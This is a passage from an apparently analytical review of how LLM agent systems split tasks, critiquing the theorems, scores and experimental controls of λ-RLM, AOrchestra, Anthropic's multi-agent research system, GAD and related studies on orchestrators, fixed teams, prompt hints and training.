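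Choosing the number of pieces at random did nearly as much damage, even though software still controlled everything. A fixed recipe with badly chosen pieces can therefore perform almost as poorly as a program written by a weak model.

λ-RLM leaves the model one planning decision, the choice of task type. Forcing that choice to "classify" lowered the score by seven points, but "classify" is the wrong plan for OOLONG, which requires adding up counts. The useful comparison would be with a system that always uses "aggregate", the plan a developer who knew the benchmark would choose. That system would need no planning decision from the model.

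The 1.5-point drop in the last row is puzzling because the aggregate plan has no filter, so removing the filter should have changed nothing. The model may sometimes have picked another task type, or the drop may be due to chance, which could easily produce a difference this small with 50 questions.

### Do the theorems support the design?

Besides proving that runs end, the developers offer a theorem about accuracy and another about the best number of pieces.

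The accuracy theorem considers the worst case, in which one wrong reply spoils the whole answer. If the model reads each piece correctly with probability *A*, and each level of combining preserves a correct answer with probability *B*, the chance of a correct final answer is at least

*A* to the power *kᵈ*, times *B* to the power *d*.

This assumes that errors in different pieces are independent. Since there are *kᵈ* pieces, the bound requires all of them to be right.

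The developers then conclude that accuracy declines slowly, as a power of the input's length, while the accuracy of a direct call declines exponentially. This doesn't follow. To get the slower decline, they raise *A* to the power *d*, the number of levels, instead of *kᵈ*, the number of pieces. The difference is very large. With *k* = 4, pieces of 8,192 tokens, 98% accuracy on each piece and perfect combining, the two formulas give:

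| Input (tokens) | Levels | Pieces | All pieces right | Figure from the number of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 2 | 16 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 524,288 | 3 | 64 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| 2,097,152 | 4 | 256 | 0.006 | 0.92 |

The theorem's bound declines exponentially, and the paper assumes rather than proves that direct calls do too. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that splitting is better on long inputs.

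In practice, λ-RLM may do much better than this bound. It can miscount many items and still correctly answer which of two categories is more common, and finding one hidden phrase depends mostly on the piece that contains it. But a model-written program also benefits from these properties of the tasks.

The planner has the same error. Before a run, it checks whether the expected accuracy reaches the developers' 80% target, but it calculates that accuracy by counting levels instead of pieces. It would accept the split in the first row of the table at 96%, although the chance that every piece is right is only 72%.

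The other theorem states that cutting into two pieces at a time minimizes cost. However, the proof only minimizes an upper bound on the cost, and the actual cost can behave differently. The developers assume that the cost of combining *k* results is proportional to *k*. Suppose an input needs 16 pieces. Cutting in two each time takes 15 combining steps of two results, or 30 units. Cutting in four takes five steps of four results, or 20 units. Cutting into 16 at once takes one step of 16 results, or 16 units. The model reads the same 16 pieces in every case, so cutting in two has the highest total cost of the three.

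The experiments don't support the theorem either. The developers say the poor result with a random number of pieces confirms it, but they attribute that result partly to the random choice sometimes being two, which they call too few. The planner sets the number of pieces with a different formula instead of the theorem, and that formula gave five in the worked example.

### Do the scores fit the algorithm?

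Five of the nine models have context windows of 128,000 tokens. Under step 3, λ-RLM sends the whole input to the model if it fits in the window, so with these models it should split nothing at the test lengths of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. At those lengths, λ-RLM should score about the same as the model alone.

The published scores are far too high to fit both the printed splitting rule and the listed test lengths. On OOLONG-Pairs, Llama-3.1-405B alone averaged 0.2% across those lengths. If λ-RLM also scored 0.2% at the four shorter lengths and 100% at the longest, its average would be about 20%, but its reported score is 64.3%. Either the tested system starts splitting much earlier than the printed rule allows, or the test items weren't spread over the listed lengths.

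The running times suggest that λ-RLM split the input earlier than its printed algorithm says. On S-NIAH, Llama-3.1-405B took 48.6 seconds to answer directly and 28.1 seconds with λ-RLM. Choosing a task type and then making the same direct call can't be faster than making the call alone, but sending several short pieces in parallel could explain the speedup. If so, the results still tell us about fixed splitting, but in a version that the printed algorithm doesn't describe.

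It is also odd that four of the scores for Qwen3-235B are identical to scores that Zhang and colleagues published for GPT-5. Both models alone score 24.0% on CodeQA, 44.0% on OOLONG and 0.1% on OOLONG-Pairs. Qwen3-235B scores 56.5% on OOLONG when it writes its own programs, the same as GPT-5 at recursion depth 2. Besides using different models, Zhang and colleagues ran OOLONG at a single length of 131,000 tokens, while λ-RLM's developers report averages over several lengths and two runs.

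The public code can't settle these questions, because its benchmark script uses different data. According to the lambda-calculus-LLM instructions, "oolong" loads questions about single documents from LongBench-v2, and "sniah" loads Sequential-NIAH. OOLONG-Pairs, which produced most of the strong models' gains, isn't listed as a supported dataset.

The instructions also include an example command that stops the ordinary recursive language model after 8 rounds. The developers report that its runs took between 5 and 12 rounds, so this limit would cut some of them short. It is unclear whether they used the limit in their experiments, but anyone repeating the comparison should set a higher one.

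### Fixing only the loop

λ-RLM takes almost every decision away from the model. *LCM*, by the company Voltropy, takes away only the job of running the loop over many items. It compares model-written loops to the GOTO statement in early programming languages, which let a program jump to any line. That was flexible, but it led to so many mistakes that programmers replaced it with a few standard kinds of loop.

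LCM's main tool for this is LLM-Map. The model prepares a file with one item per line and makes a single request. The software sends the items to 16 workers in parallel and checks each reply against the format the model specified. If a reply has the wrong format, the software sends back a description of the error and retries, up to a limit, then marks the item as failed. It saves the results in another file, so neither the items nor the answers fill the main model's context window.

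A program that a model writes mid-task would rarely include all of this. For example, the software records which items are pending, finished or failed, which guards against skipped batches.

The model still makes the decisions that depend most on the question. It decides whether to use the tool and what counts as an item. On the 3,000 questions, it could make each question an item, which would take 3,000 calls, or put 100 questions in each item, which would take 30. It also writes the code that combines the answers. Voltropy didn't build a tool for this because, in its experience, a short script written for the task works better. λ-RLM instead uses fixed combining rules and would need a new plan for any question that fits none of the six.

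Voltropy built LCM into a coding agent called Volt and reports that Volt outscored Claude Code on OOLONG at every input length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6 as their main model, which is much stronger than any model in λ-RLM's tests. The reported result suggests that fixed loops can still help when the model is good at code.

But the comparison can't show how much the loop contributed. Volt also handles memory differently, summarising older messages while keeping the originals, and the two agents come from different codebases. Volt is a modified version of OpenCode, so a test against unmodified OpenCode with the same model would have removed many of the other differences. To isolate the loop's effect, Voltropy would need to run Volt with LLM-Map switched off and let the model write its own loops.

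## Do orchestrators that create their own subagents beat fixed teams?

Most of the systems described so far give each subtask to a single model call or a standard executor. An orchestrator instead gives it to a subagent, which can search the web, run commands or edit files for dozens of steps. In a fixed team, a developer decides before the run how many agents there are, what role each has and where each sends its results.

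There is little evidence that orchestrators that create their own subagents do better than fixed teams. One experiment ran both under the same limits on two benchmarks with two models. The fixed chain of agents beat the subagents created during the run in two of the four comparisons, tied in one and lost the other by a single task. Other studies report large gains from orchestrators, but mostly compared with a single agent, and often with much more computation.

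### How an orchestrator handles a task

*AOrchestra* describes an orchestrator that can't do any of the work itself. The system runs as follows:

1. The orchestrator reads the task and the reports from any earlier subagents.
2. It either finishes with an answer or delegates. To delegate, it writes an instruction and a context (the earlier findings that the subagent should know), and picks a set of tools and a model.
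3. The controller starts a subagent with these four things. The subagent doesn't see the rest of the orchestrator's history.
4. The subagent works until it reports back or reaches 50 steps.
5. Another model call reads the record of its work and summarises what is done and what remains.
6. The orchestrator decides again, up to a limit of ten delegations.

One test question comes from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. It asks how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art have a visible hand. In its first instruction, the orchestrator told a subagent to find the exhibition, locate the figures, look at the images and count the hands. It also suggested catalogue numbers, but these belonged to unrelated drawings, so its second instruction included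 a warning not to use them. The fifth subagent ran out of time, but it had found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator passed this on to the sixth. By the seventh delegation, the orchestrator had a tentative answer of 11. It had more subagents check whether other figures had paws instead of hands, then gave 11 as its final answer, which was correct, after a run that cost $3.06.

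The orchestrator used partial results well, but it barely divided the task. In each of its first four instructions, it asked one subagent for the final count. An obvious split would have been to give each image to a separate subagent and add up the answers in code. Its approach was closer to Reflexion, which retries the whole task with notes on what went wrong.

Other runs also needed many attempts. AOrchestra solved 132 of the 165 GAIA questions, and 34 of the 132 took more than five delegations.

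### Better splits or more attempts?

The table compares AOrchestra with four other agents, all using Gemini-3-Flash. The first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks solved in one run, and the second is the percentage solved in at least one of three runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software.

| System | GAIA (165 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (70) | SWE-bench Verified (100) |
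|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 49.1 / 66.1 | 28.6 / 47.1 | 64 / 82 |
| OpenHands | 66.1 / 72.7 | 31.4 / 51.4 | 48 / 66 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 58.2 / 68.5 | 34.3 / 50.0 | 56 / 85 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 32.9 / 48.6 | 22 / 42 |
| AOrchestra | 80.0 / 86.1 | 52.9 / 57.1 | 82 / 86 |

In a single run, AOrchestra leads the next best system by 14 to 19 points. (The abstract gives the overall gain as 16.28% in relative terms and the conclusion gives it as 16.28 points. The detailed scores support neither: averaged over the three benchmarks, the lead over the best baseline is 22 points.)

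When every system has three runs, AOrchestra's lead shrinks to 6 points on Terminal-Bench and 1 on SWE-bench. A single AOrchestra run can include ten attempts by subagents, so much of its advantage on these two benchmarks may come from retrying. AOrchestra does have to recognise a good attempt by itself, which is a different skill from splitting a task well, while the three-run score counts a task as solved if any run succeeds.

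On Terminal-Bench, the orchestrator could hardly have split the work. According to its prompt, each subagent starts in a fresh container, a clean copy of the computer system, and the previous subagent's work is lost. Three subagents therefore can't each install part of a program. The orchestrator can only pass on notes about what worked, and the last subagent has to do everything again. The substantial gains from adding the orchestrator therefore come from retrying with good notes. AOrchestra tested the same kinds of subagent with and without it, and adding it raised the ReAct agent's score from 28.6% to 48.6% and Mini-SWE-Agent's from 34.3% to 44.3%.

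The results also depend on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the subagent, AOrchestra led the best baseline by 4 to 6 points on GAIA and by one task on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, it led by 2 points with Haiku but trailed by 8 with DeepSeek. Gemini-3-Flash was still the orchestrator throughout, while the baselines used only DeepSeek or Haiku.

The AOrchestra paper allowed each baseline 500 steps, to match ten subagents with 50 steps each, but spending still differed widely. With Gemini-3-Flash, AOrchestra cost $0.79 per GAIA question and ReAct cost $0.07. The orchestrator was still good value in some pairings. With DeepSeek subagents it scored 67.9% for $0.14 a question, while ReAct with the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.9% for $0.19. The paper gives no costs for OpenHands, the strongest baseline on GAIA.

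Claude Code is the only baseline that resembles a fixed team, since it can call subagents whose roles a developer has written in advance. With Claude Haiku on Terminal-Bench, it scored 34.3% and AOrchestra scored 35.7%, a difference of one task. Over three runs, they tied at 45.7%. AOrchestra scored much higher on SWE-bench, but Claude Code scored so far below a plain ReAct loop there that its setup probably didn't suit the test.

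A smaller experiment isolates one of the orchestrator's decisions, what each subagent should know. On 50 GAIA questions, the developers changed only the subagents' context and kept their model, tools and system prompt the same. They report scores of 86% with no context, 84% with the orchestrator's whole history and 96% with context that the orchestrator selected. But their scores for each difficulty level work out to overall scores of 84%, 84% and 92%, which would make the gain four questions. Selecting the context seems useful, but a fixed team could do that too.

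### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that more clearly splits tasks. A lead agent reads the user's question, works out a plan and saves it outside the context window in case the window fills up. It then starts subagents, typically three to five, which search in parallel and report what they find. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to start more subagents. When it has enough information, a separate agent adds citations to the final report.

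With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents, the system did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic publishes neither the questions nor the two scores. In its example, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched one item at a time and failed, while the lead agent divided the work among subagents and succeeded. But the question is the same for every company, so a developer could have written a fixed recipe that looks up the companies and sends one subagent to each. The example shows the benefit of working in parallel, which a fixed recipe would also provide.

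Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to their using enough tokens. In its data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in scores. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

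The 80% and 90.2% figures come from different tests, so we can't conclude that tokens account for 80% of the gain. An agent may also use more tokens because its search is going well and it has more to read. To measure how much splitting the task adds, Anthropic would have to give the single agent the same number of tokens, for example by running it four times and choosing the best answer.

The developers also made more of the decisions than the description of the lead agent suggests. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules to the prompt. Under these rules, a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents, and complex research might need more than ten. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction, "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip shortage while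 two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now tells the lead agent to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

### A fixed chain against subagents created during the run

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the direct comparison in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They tested several fixed teams. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with the others, and in a full network every agent can message every other. MetaGPT assigns the roles of a software company, such as product manager and architect. They also tested two systems that delegate during the run. One uses subagents in the style of Anthropic's, and the other is Magentic-One, whose orchestrator tracks progress and hands out work.

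Before the main experiment, they audited these six systems and a single agent on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all of them. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step helped towards the goal. The multi-agent systems went off track two to five times as often as the single agent, nearly always by repeating something an agent had already tried. Between 4% and 30% of the messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. New agents made up to 2.3 times as many tool errors in their first two steps as they did later, apparently because they lacked background.

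Shen and colleagues blame predefined roles and a fixed order of work for the systems going off track. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the six systems create or assign work during the run and had the same problem. Separate contexts are a more likely cause, since an agent that can't see what another has tried will often try it again, whether a person or a model designed the team.

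The table below gives the percentage of tasks solved. Hard-51 is a set of 51 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The last row shows GAD, the system Shen and colleagues built.

| System | Sonnet 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Sonnet 4.6, Hard-51 | Qwen3.7-Plus, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.7-Plus, Hard-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, ReAct | 57.3 | 27.5 | 56.2 | 31.4 |
| Single agent, Terminus-2 | 52.8 | 64.7 | 55.0 | 27.5 |
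| Chain | 58.4 | 39.2 | 51.7 | 25.5 |
| Star | 56.2 | 43.1 | 52.8 | 15.7 |
| Full network | 56.2 | 39.2 | 49.4 | 23.5 |
| MetaGPT | 46.1 | 31.4 | 51.7 | 29.4 |
| Subagents created during the run | 52.8 | 17.6 | 51.7 | 27.5 |
| Magentic-One | 36.0 | 27.5 | 48.3 | 25.5 |
| GAD | 71.9 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 33.3 |

With Sonnet, the chain solved five more tasks than the created subagents on Terminal-Bench and eleven more on Hard-51. With Qwen, the two tied on Terminal-Bench, and the subagents solved one more task on Hard-51. Only the eleven-task gap is large enough to mean much. That gap fits Anthropic's warning that most coding tasks have few parts that agents can work on independently.

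The teams that the model created also did worse than a single plain ReAct agent in all four columns, though the fixed teams often did too.

The design of the scaffold made a much larger difference than the choice between the chain and the created subagents. On Hard-51, Sonnet solved 27.5% of the tasks as a single agent in a ReAct loop and 64.7% as a single agent in another scaffold, Terminus-2.

All the systems had the same budget per task. For GAD, this was up to 1,000 tool calls and 2,000 model calls, with no limit on tokens. These limits are generous, so the systems may still have used very different numbers of calls and tokens.

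### What GAD gains from splitting

GAD scored highest in every column, and its model decides whether to split. It works like this:

1. A single agent starts on the whole task. At each step it can run a command, search the results that other agents have shared, ask for a check of its work or ask to split the task.
2. A request to split must cite earlier steps that revealed a specific obstacle or a missing prerequisite. The prompt says that a task being broad is not a good enough reason.
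3. The request lists up to four subtasks, each with a goal, conditions for accepting the result and any other subtasks it depends on. Ordinary code rejects the request if it cites no evidence, exceeds a limit or makes subtasks depend on each other in a circle.
4. New agents work on the subtasks and can split them again. Each agent sees the original task, its own goal and the checked results it depends on.
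5. When all the subtasks have passed their checks, the first agent resumes. Its own result must still pass a check against the original goal.

GAD decomposes tasks as needed, but it relies less than ADaPT on an executor's report of success. When an agent reports that it has finished, the controller runs any available tests, and then a fresh call to the same model reviews the evidence. Advani's results suggest that the review alone would be weak, so the tests are probably important.

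To test whether splitting helped, Shen and colleagues reran the tasks that GAD had split, this time with splitting switched off. The number solved fell from 7 to 3 out of 15 on Terminal-Bench, and from 15 to 10 out of 24 on SWE-bench Pro.

This is the paper's cleanest test of the decision to split, because the rest of the scaffold stayed the same. But the numbers are small, and the version without splitting may have had an unusual disadvantage. Each GAD agent sees only its seven most recent steps, plus selected results. An agent doing a long task alone therefore can't see most of its own work, while each subagent starts with an empty history. An ordinary single agent with a longer history might lose less. The control also doesn't split tasks, so the experiment can't show whether GAD's splits were better than ones a developer would have written.

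Splitting explains only part of GAD's lead over the other systems. With Sonnet on Terminal-Bench, GAD solved 64 tasks and the chain solved 52. When Shen and colleagues switched off splitting and the other forms of collaboration, GAD still solved 60. With Qwen, GAD solved seven more tasks than the ReAct agent but split only 2 of the 89, so splitting can explain at most two of those seven.

More careful checking is one possible explanation. In an audit of single agents, Shen and colleagues divided the runs into three groups by the share of output that went into verification. Agents solved 36% of tasks in the group with the least verification and 74% in the group with the most. This correlation doesn't show that verification caused the success, because an agent that is stuck may never produce anything to verify.

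Splitting tasks seems to matter more on Hard-51. With Sonnet, GAD solved 34 tasks, but only 27 when its agents didn't collaborate. However, Terminus-2, a single agent with a good scaffold, solved almost as many as the full team, at 33.

GAD also used fewer tokens than the other multi-agent systems. On Terminal-Bench tasks solved by both GAD and the system it was compared with, GAD's median was about 50,000 tokens with Sonnet, while the others used 105,000 to 170,000. GAD probably saves most of these tokens by running most tasks with a single agent instead of splitting them.

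### Which tasks suit a team?

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks with up to nine models, 260 combinations in all. In an independent team, several agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator that divides the task and collects the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents. The table compares the average scores of the worst and best teams with the single agent's, showing the change for each.

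| Benchmark | Type of task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts in documents | −35% | +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

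On Finance Agent, the centralised team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because several agents could follow different lines of research at once. On PlanCraft, it lowered the score from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent can craft a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were pointless because looking up the recipe is instant and every agent can already see the inventory.

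The orchestrator model split the task badly, but the developers had already decided to use a team. The single agent could finish in three turns because it didn't have to divide the work. ADaPT, which tries a task before splitting it, did well on TextCraft, a similar crafting game. The games and models differ, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that deciding whether to split a task matters more than deciding where to split it.

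Kim and colleagues found three properties that predict whether a team will help. Teams do better when the parts of a task are independent and worse when each step depends on the last. They also do worse when a task needs many tools, because each agent has only part of the budget and must use some of its share on coordination. Teams tend to stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45% on the task.

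The 45% threshold isn't a reliable rule. On Workbench, the single agent averaged 62.9% and the decentralised team still did slightly better. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effect of task type. PlanCraft, for example, has both a high single-agent score and steps that depend on each other. A formula based on such properties explained only 37% of the variation in scores, but it picked the best architecture in 87% of the held-out cases.

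Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each run's record, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

The study matched budgets more closely than most others by giving the single agent and the teams the same maximum total number of iterations, so each agent in a team had fewer. This makes its gain on Finance Agent more convincing than Anthropic's 90.2%, since extra computation is a less likely explanation. However, actual use still differed. By the study's measure of overhead, the centralised team took nearly four times as many turns as the single agent.

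### Long and short tasks on a phone

Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, tested a system that operates Android phones. A planner writes a list of subgoals, and four other model roles track the subgoals, read the screen, decide what to do and turn each decision into an action. The researchers compared this system with a version that gives all of these jobs to one agent but keeps the other features, such as checking that typed text is correct.

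The full system succeeded 79.4% of the time on 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, which uses real apps such as calendars and maps. The version without decomposition succeeded 53.3% of the time. The difference of 26.1 points has a 95% confidence interval of 16.7 to 35.6, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result also goes against the 45% rule, because the single agent was already above 45%.

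On MobileMiniWoB++, whose tasks are short interactions with simple web pages, the full system instead scored lower than the version without decomposition, at 70.2% compared with 78.2%. That difference could be due to chance, but the full system also cost more, at $0.63 per task compared with $0.38. A list of subgoals offered little benefit because the whole task fitted on one screen.

This experiment provides little evidence about whether a developer or a model should choose the split, because Favreau and colleagues removed the developer's five fixed roles and the planner model's subgoals together. Both versions had the same limits on steps and time, but the full system probably used more computation because it made calls for several roles.

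Another of their tests suggests that the quality of the subgoals wasn't critical. They replaced the frontier model with a small one, Qwen3-VL-8B, in every role except the one that decides what to do next. The success rate was 79.4%, compared with 78.9% when every role used the frontier model. When they also gave the deciding role a weak model, success fell to 10%. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that a larger executor helped more than a larger planner on maths problems.

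It is also unclear why the five roles helped so much. Favreau and colleagues introduced them mainly to keep each agent's context short and focused. But when they classified 105 failures of their simplest single agent, only 12 were due to problems with context. The largest single cause, with 31 failures, was misreading the screen or choosing the wrong element on it. The roles may have helped in another way, for example by making the system recheck the screen and its progress before each action.

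### Which results are about choosing the split?

| Comparison | What differed | Budget | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AOrchestra* and single agents | Orchestrator, notes passed between attempts | Same step limit, but up to 11 times the cost of ReAct on GAIA | Retrying with fresh agents |
| Anthropic's system and one agent | Lead agent with parallel subagents | Nearly 4 times the tokens in typical use | Having several agents |
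| Chain and created subagents (Shen and colleagues) | Who sets the roles and the order of work | Same limits, no cap on tokens | Choosing the team and the split |
| GAD with and without splitting (Shen and colleagues) | Whether the agent may split | Same limits | Choosing whether to split |
| Teams and one agent (Kim and colleagues) | Coordination structure | Same maximum iterations | Having several agents |
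| Phone agent with and without roles (Favreau and colleagues) | Five fixed roles and a planner | Same limits on steps and time | Having several roles |

Only the two comparisons by Shen and colleagues vary a choice that the model makes about how to split a task. Their results differ because they test different choices. GAD did better when its agent could split a task after meeting an obstacle. The created subagents did no better than a chain, and sometimes much worse. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who chose the split, because the chain and the subagents also pass information in different ways.

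*AdaptOrch* (Yu, 2026) tests a choice between these two. A model lists the subtasks and their dependencies, and a fixed rule then picks the arrangement of agents. If no subtask depends on another, they all run in parallel. If each subtask depends on the one before it, they run in sequence. For mixed cases, the rule picks a lead agent with subagents, a parallel run or a series of parallel stages, depending on the number of subtasks and how closely they are connected.

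Yu reports that this improves results by 12–23% over systems that use the same models in a fixed arrangement. This supports matching the arrangement to the task, although ordinary code makes the final choice. The models are small and old, such as GPT-4o-mini, and Yu calibrated the rule's thresholds in the same experiments, which may make the rule look better than it is. Yu also offers a proof that the arrangement matters more than the model when models are about equally good. The proof measures the arrangement's effect by how much faster parallel work finishes, so it doesn't show whether the answers are more accurate.

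A better test would compare the orchestrator with a few fixed teams built from the ways it most often splits up practice tasks. Both would run on new tasks with the same subagents, the same rules for sharing context and the same number of tokens. Any advantage for the orchestrator would then have to come from adapting to each task, since the fixed teams would already use the splits that it generally favors.

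## How well do models choose, and do hints or training help?

Current models can often carry out a good split that they would not have chosen on their own. In the clearest test, advice from developers raised a recursive language model's score on maths problems from 5.6% to 32%, with no change to the model. Training also helps, but some of the benefit comes from the model learning to use the scaffold correctly or to look things up, rather than from better splits.

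### What hints changed on LongCoT-mini

LongCoT-mini is a benchmark of hard problems made of subproblems that depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on it, both alone and as a recursive language model with one level of subcalls. They ran each version with and without hints on how to split the problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Domain | Model alone | Model alone, with hints | Recursive | Recursive, with hints |
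|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the recursive version scored 12 points higher overall than the model alone, but all of that gain came from chemistry, logic and chess. In maths and computer science, it solved about a quarter as many problems as the model alone.

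The hints laid out a procedure for the main model to follow:

1. Make one subcall that lists the subproblems, copied word for word, along with which ones depend on which and how to build the final answer. This subcall must not solve anything.
2. Send all the subproblems that are ready to subcalls in one batch, and write any earlier answers they need into the requests.
3. Check each answer before using it, for example by asking again in different words and accepting the answer only if both replies agree.
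4. If subproblems depend on each other in a circle, guess one answer, solve the rest and test the guess.
5. Assemble the final answer from the stored results.

Zhang and colleagues also forbade the main model to do any of the maths, whether in its own reasoning or in code. They listed signs that the model was going wrong, such as fewer than three batches of subcalls after two turns.

These hints are closer to a fixed recipe than their name suggests. The developers decided that the model should always split the problem and leave all the solving to subcalls, and they decided how to check and combine the results. The model still had to work out where to split, but it was told to copy each question word for word, which implies that many of the problems already state their subproblems. The 15-point overall gain from the hints is therefore evidence for letting a developer make most of the decisions.

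The unhinted model's main mistake in maths was probably trying to do the work itself instead of delegating it. Zhang and colleagues warn in the hints that trying to "think harder in the REPL" scores about 0%, and they tell the model several times to stop writing code that solves the problem, which suggests they had seen it do this. Solving the problem in code suits chess and logic much better, because a program can search through the possibilities, and the unhinted model did very well on both.

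The same model solved far more maths and computer science problems once it had the procedure, so it could evidently carry out a split that it had failed to choose. Zhang and colleagues also gave similar hints, without the details about subcalls, to the model alone, and its score fell in four of the five domains. The hints explained how to split the problems, but the model had to work through every part in a single chain of reasoning, which often became confused.

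The exception was maths, where the model alone with hints scored 37%, the highest maths score in the table, so on these problems the hints helped and the subcalls added nothing. Zhang and colleagues' claim that the hinted recursive version beat the model alone in every domain is true only when the model alone had no hints.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Checking every answer takes extra calls, so the hinted runs may have used more computation. The developers also wrote the hints for this benchmark, apparently after seeing how models failed on it. If they refined the hints on the test problems, the 65.6% would overstate how well the same advice would work on new problems.

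### How examples in the prompt affect the first split

In a separate experiment on OOLONG, Zhang and colleagues varied the worked examples in GPT-5's system prompt and classified the first split the model tried in each run. Examples of complete runs improved the first split and the final score, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. The model often recovered from a bad first split, but the first split still mattered for the final score.

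GPT-5 makes roughly ten subcalls on an OOLONG question, but it may be copying that number from an example in the usual prompt rather than choosing it. The example code cuts a text of about a million characters into ten pieces and runs the same question on each. A researcher could test for copying by changing the ten in the example to thirty and seeing whether the number of subcalls rises too.

A prompt that works for one model can fail for another. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder the prompt they had written for GPT-5, it made thousands of subcalls on basic tasks. The warning they added to prevent this is somewhat unclear. They recommend putting about 200,000 characters into each call, but their example divides 1,000 lines into groups of five, which fits that advice only if each line is about 40,000 characters long.

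### Training a small model to write its own splits

Qwen3-8B's results against λ-RLM showed that it is bad at writing its own splits. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by training it to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-Coder. They collected 2,250 runs of Qwen3-Coder as a recursive language model on 750 long-context tasks, with Qwen3-8B answering the subcalls. They discarded runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, then trained Qwen3-8B on the remaining 1,072 to reproduce what Qwen3-Coder had written at each turn.

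The resulting model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, had a median relative improvement of 28.3% over the untrained one across the four main benchmarks, and it ran more than three times as fast. Training used tasks unrelated to those benchmarks and took only 48 GPU-hours, partly because Zhang and colleagues trained it only for the main model's role. Subcalls are ordinary requests, which Qwen3-8B could already handle.

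Some of the improvement probably came from using the scaffold correctly rather than from splitting tasks better. Qwen3-Coder misused the marker for returning a typed answer in 16% of turns and the marker for returning a variable in 13%. Zhang and colleagues corrected these errors with a script before training and report that this made the final model much better. Qwen3-Coder's failure to return its finished list of 8,515 pairs, described earlier, was a problem of this kind.

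The training data also wasn't selected for good splits. Any run that took more than one turn and scored above zero could stay in, so Qwen3-8B may have learned to imitate wasteful splits along with efficient ones.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to count and reproduce particular passages in a long text. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to correct answers. The training texts had up to 64,000 tokens and two relevant passages, but the model also improved on texts with up to a million tokens and eight relevant passages. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since a loop that works on a short text usually works on a long one. All the tasks had the same form, so the model may have learned one good recipe instead of how to choose between recipes.

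### Can training teach a model when to split?

*DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) more directly tests the decision whether to split a task. Its main agent, Qwen3.5-27B, can answer a question itself or write a JavaScript program that runs subagents in sequence or in parallel. After reading the program's results, the agent can answer or write another program. The subagents are untrained copies of the same model, and each sees only what the program gives it.

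Li and colleagues trained the main agent in two stages. In the first, it learned from 2,257 programs written by a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Max, that had led to correct answers. In the second, it learned from 712 of these that another model had judged free of three defects:

- The main agent presents an unsupported claim to the subagents as a fact.
- The instructions push a subagent towards an expected answer when it is supposed to be checking the work.
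- A subagent doesn't receive information that it needs.

They then tested the agent when it had to answer directly, when it had to use subagents, and when it could choose between the two. Before training, the agent scored 10.75 percentage points lower when it could choose than when it had to use subagents. The gap fell to 1.02 points after the first training stage and 0.14 after the second. When the trained agent could choose, it answered 47.1% of the questions directly and used an average of 2.44 subagents per question, about 41% fewer than the 4.16 it used when it had to use them.

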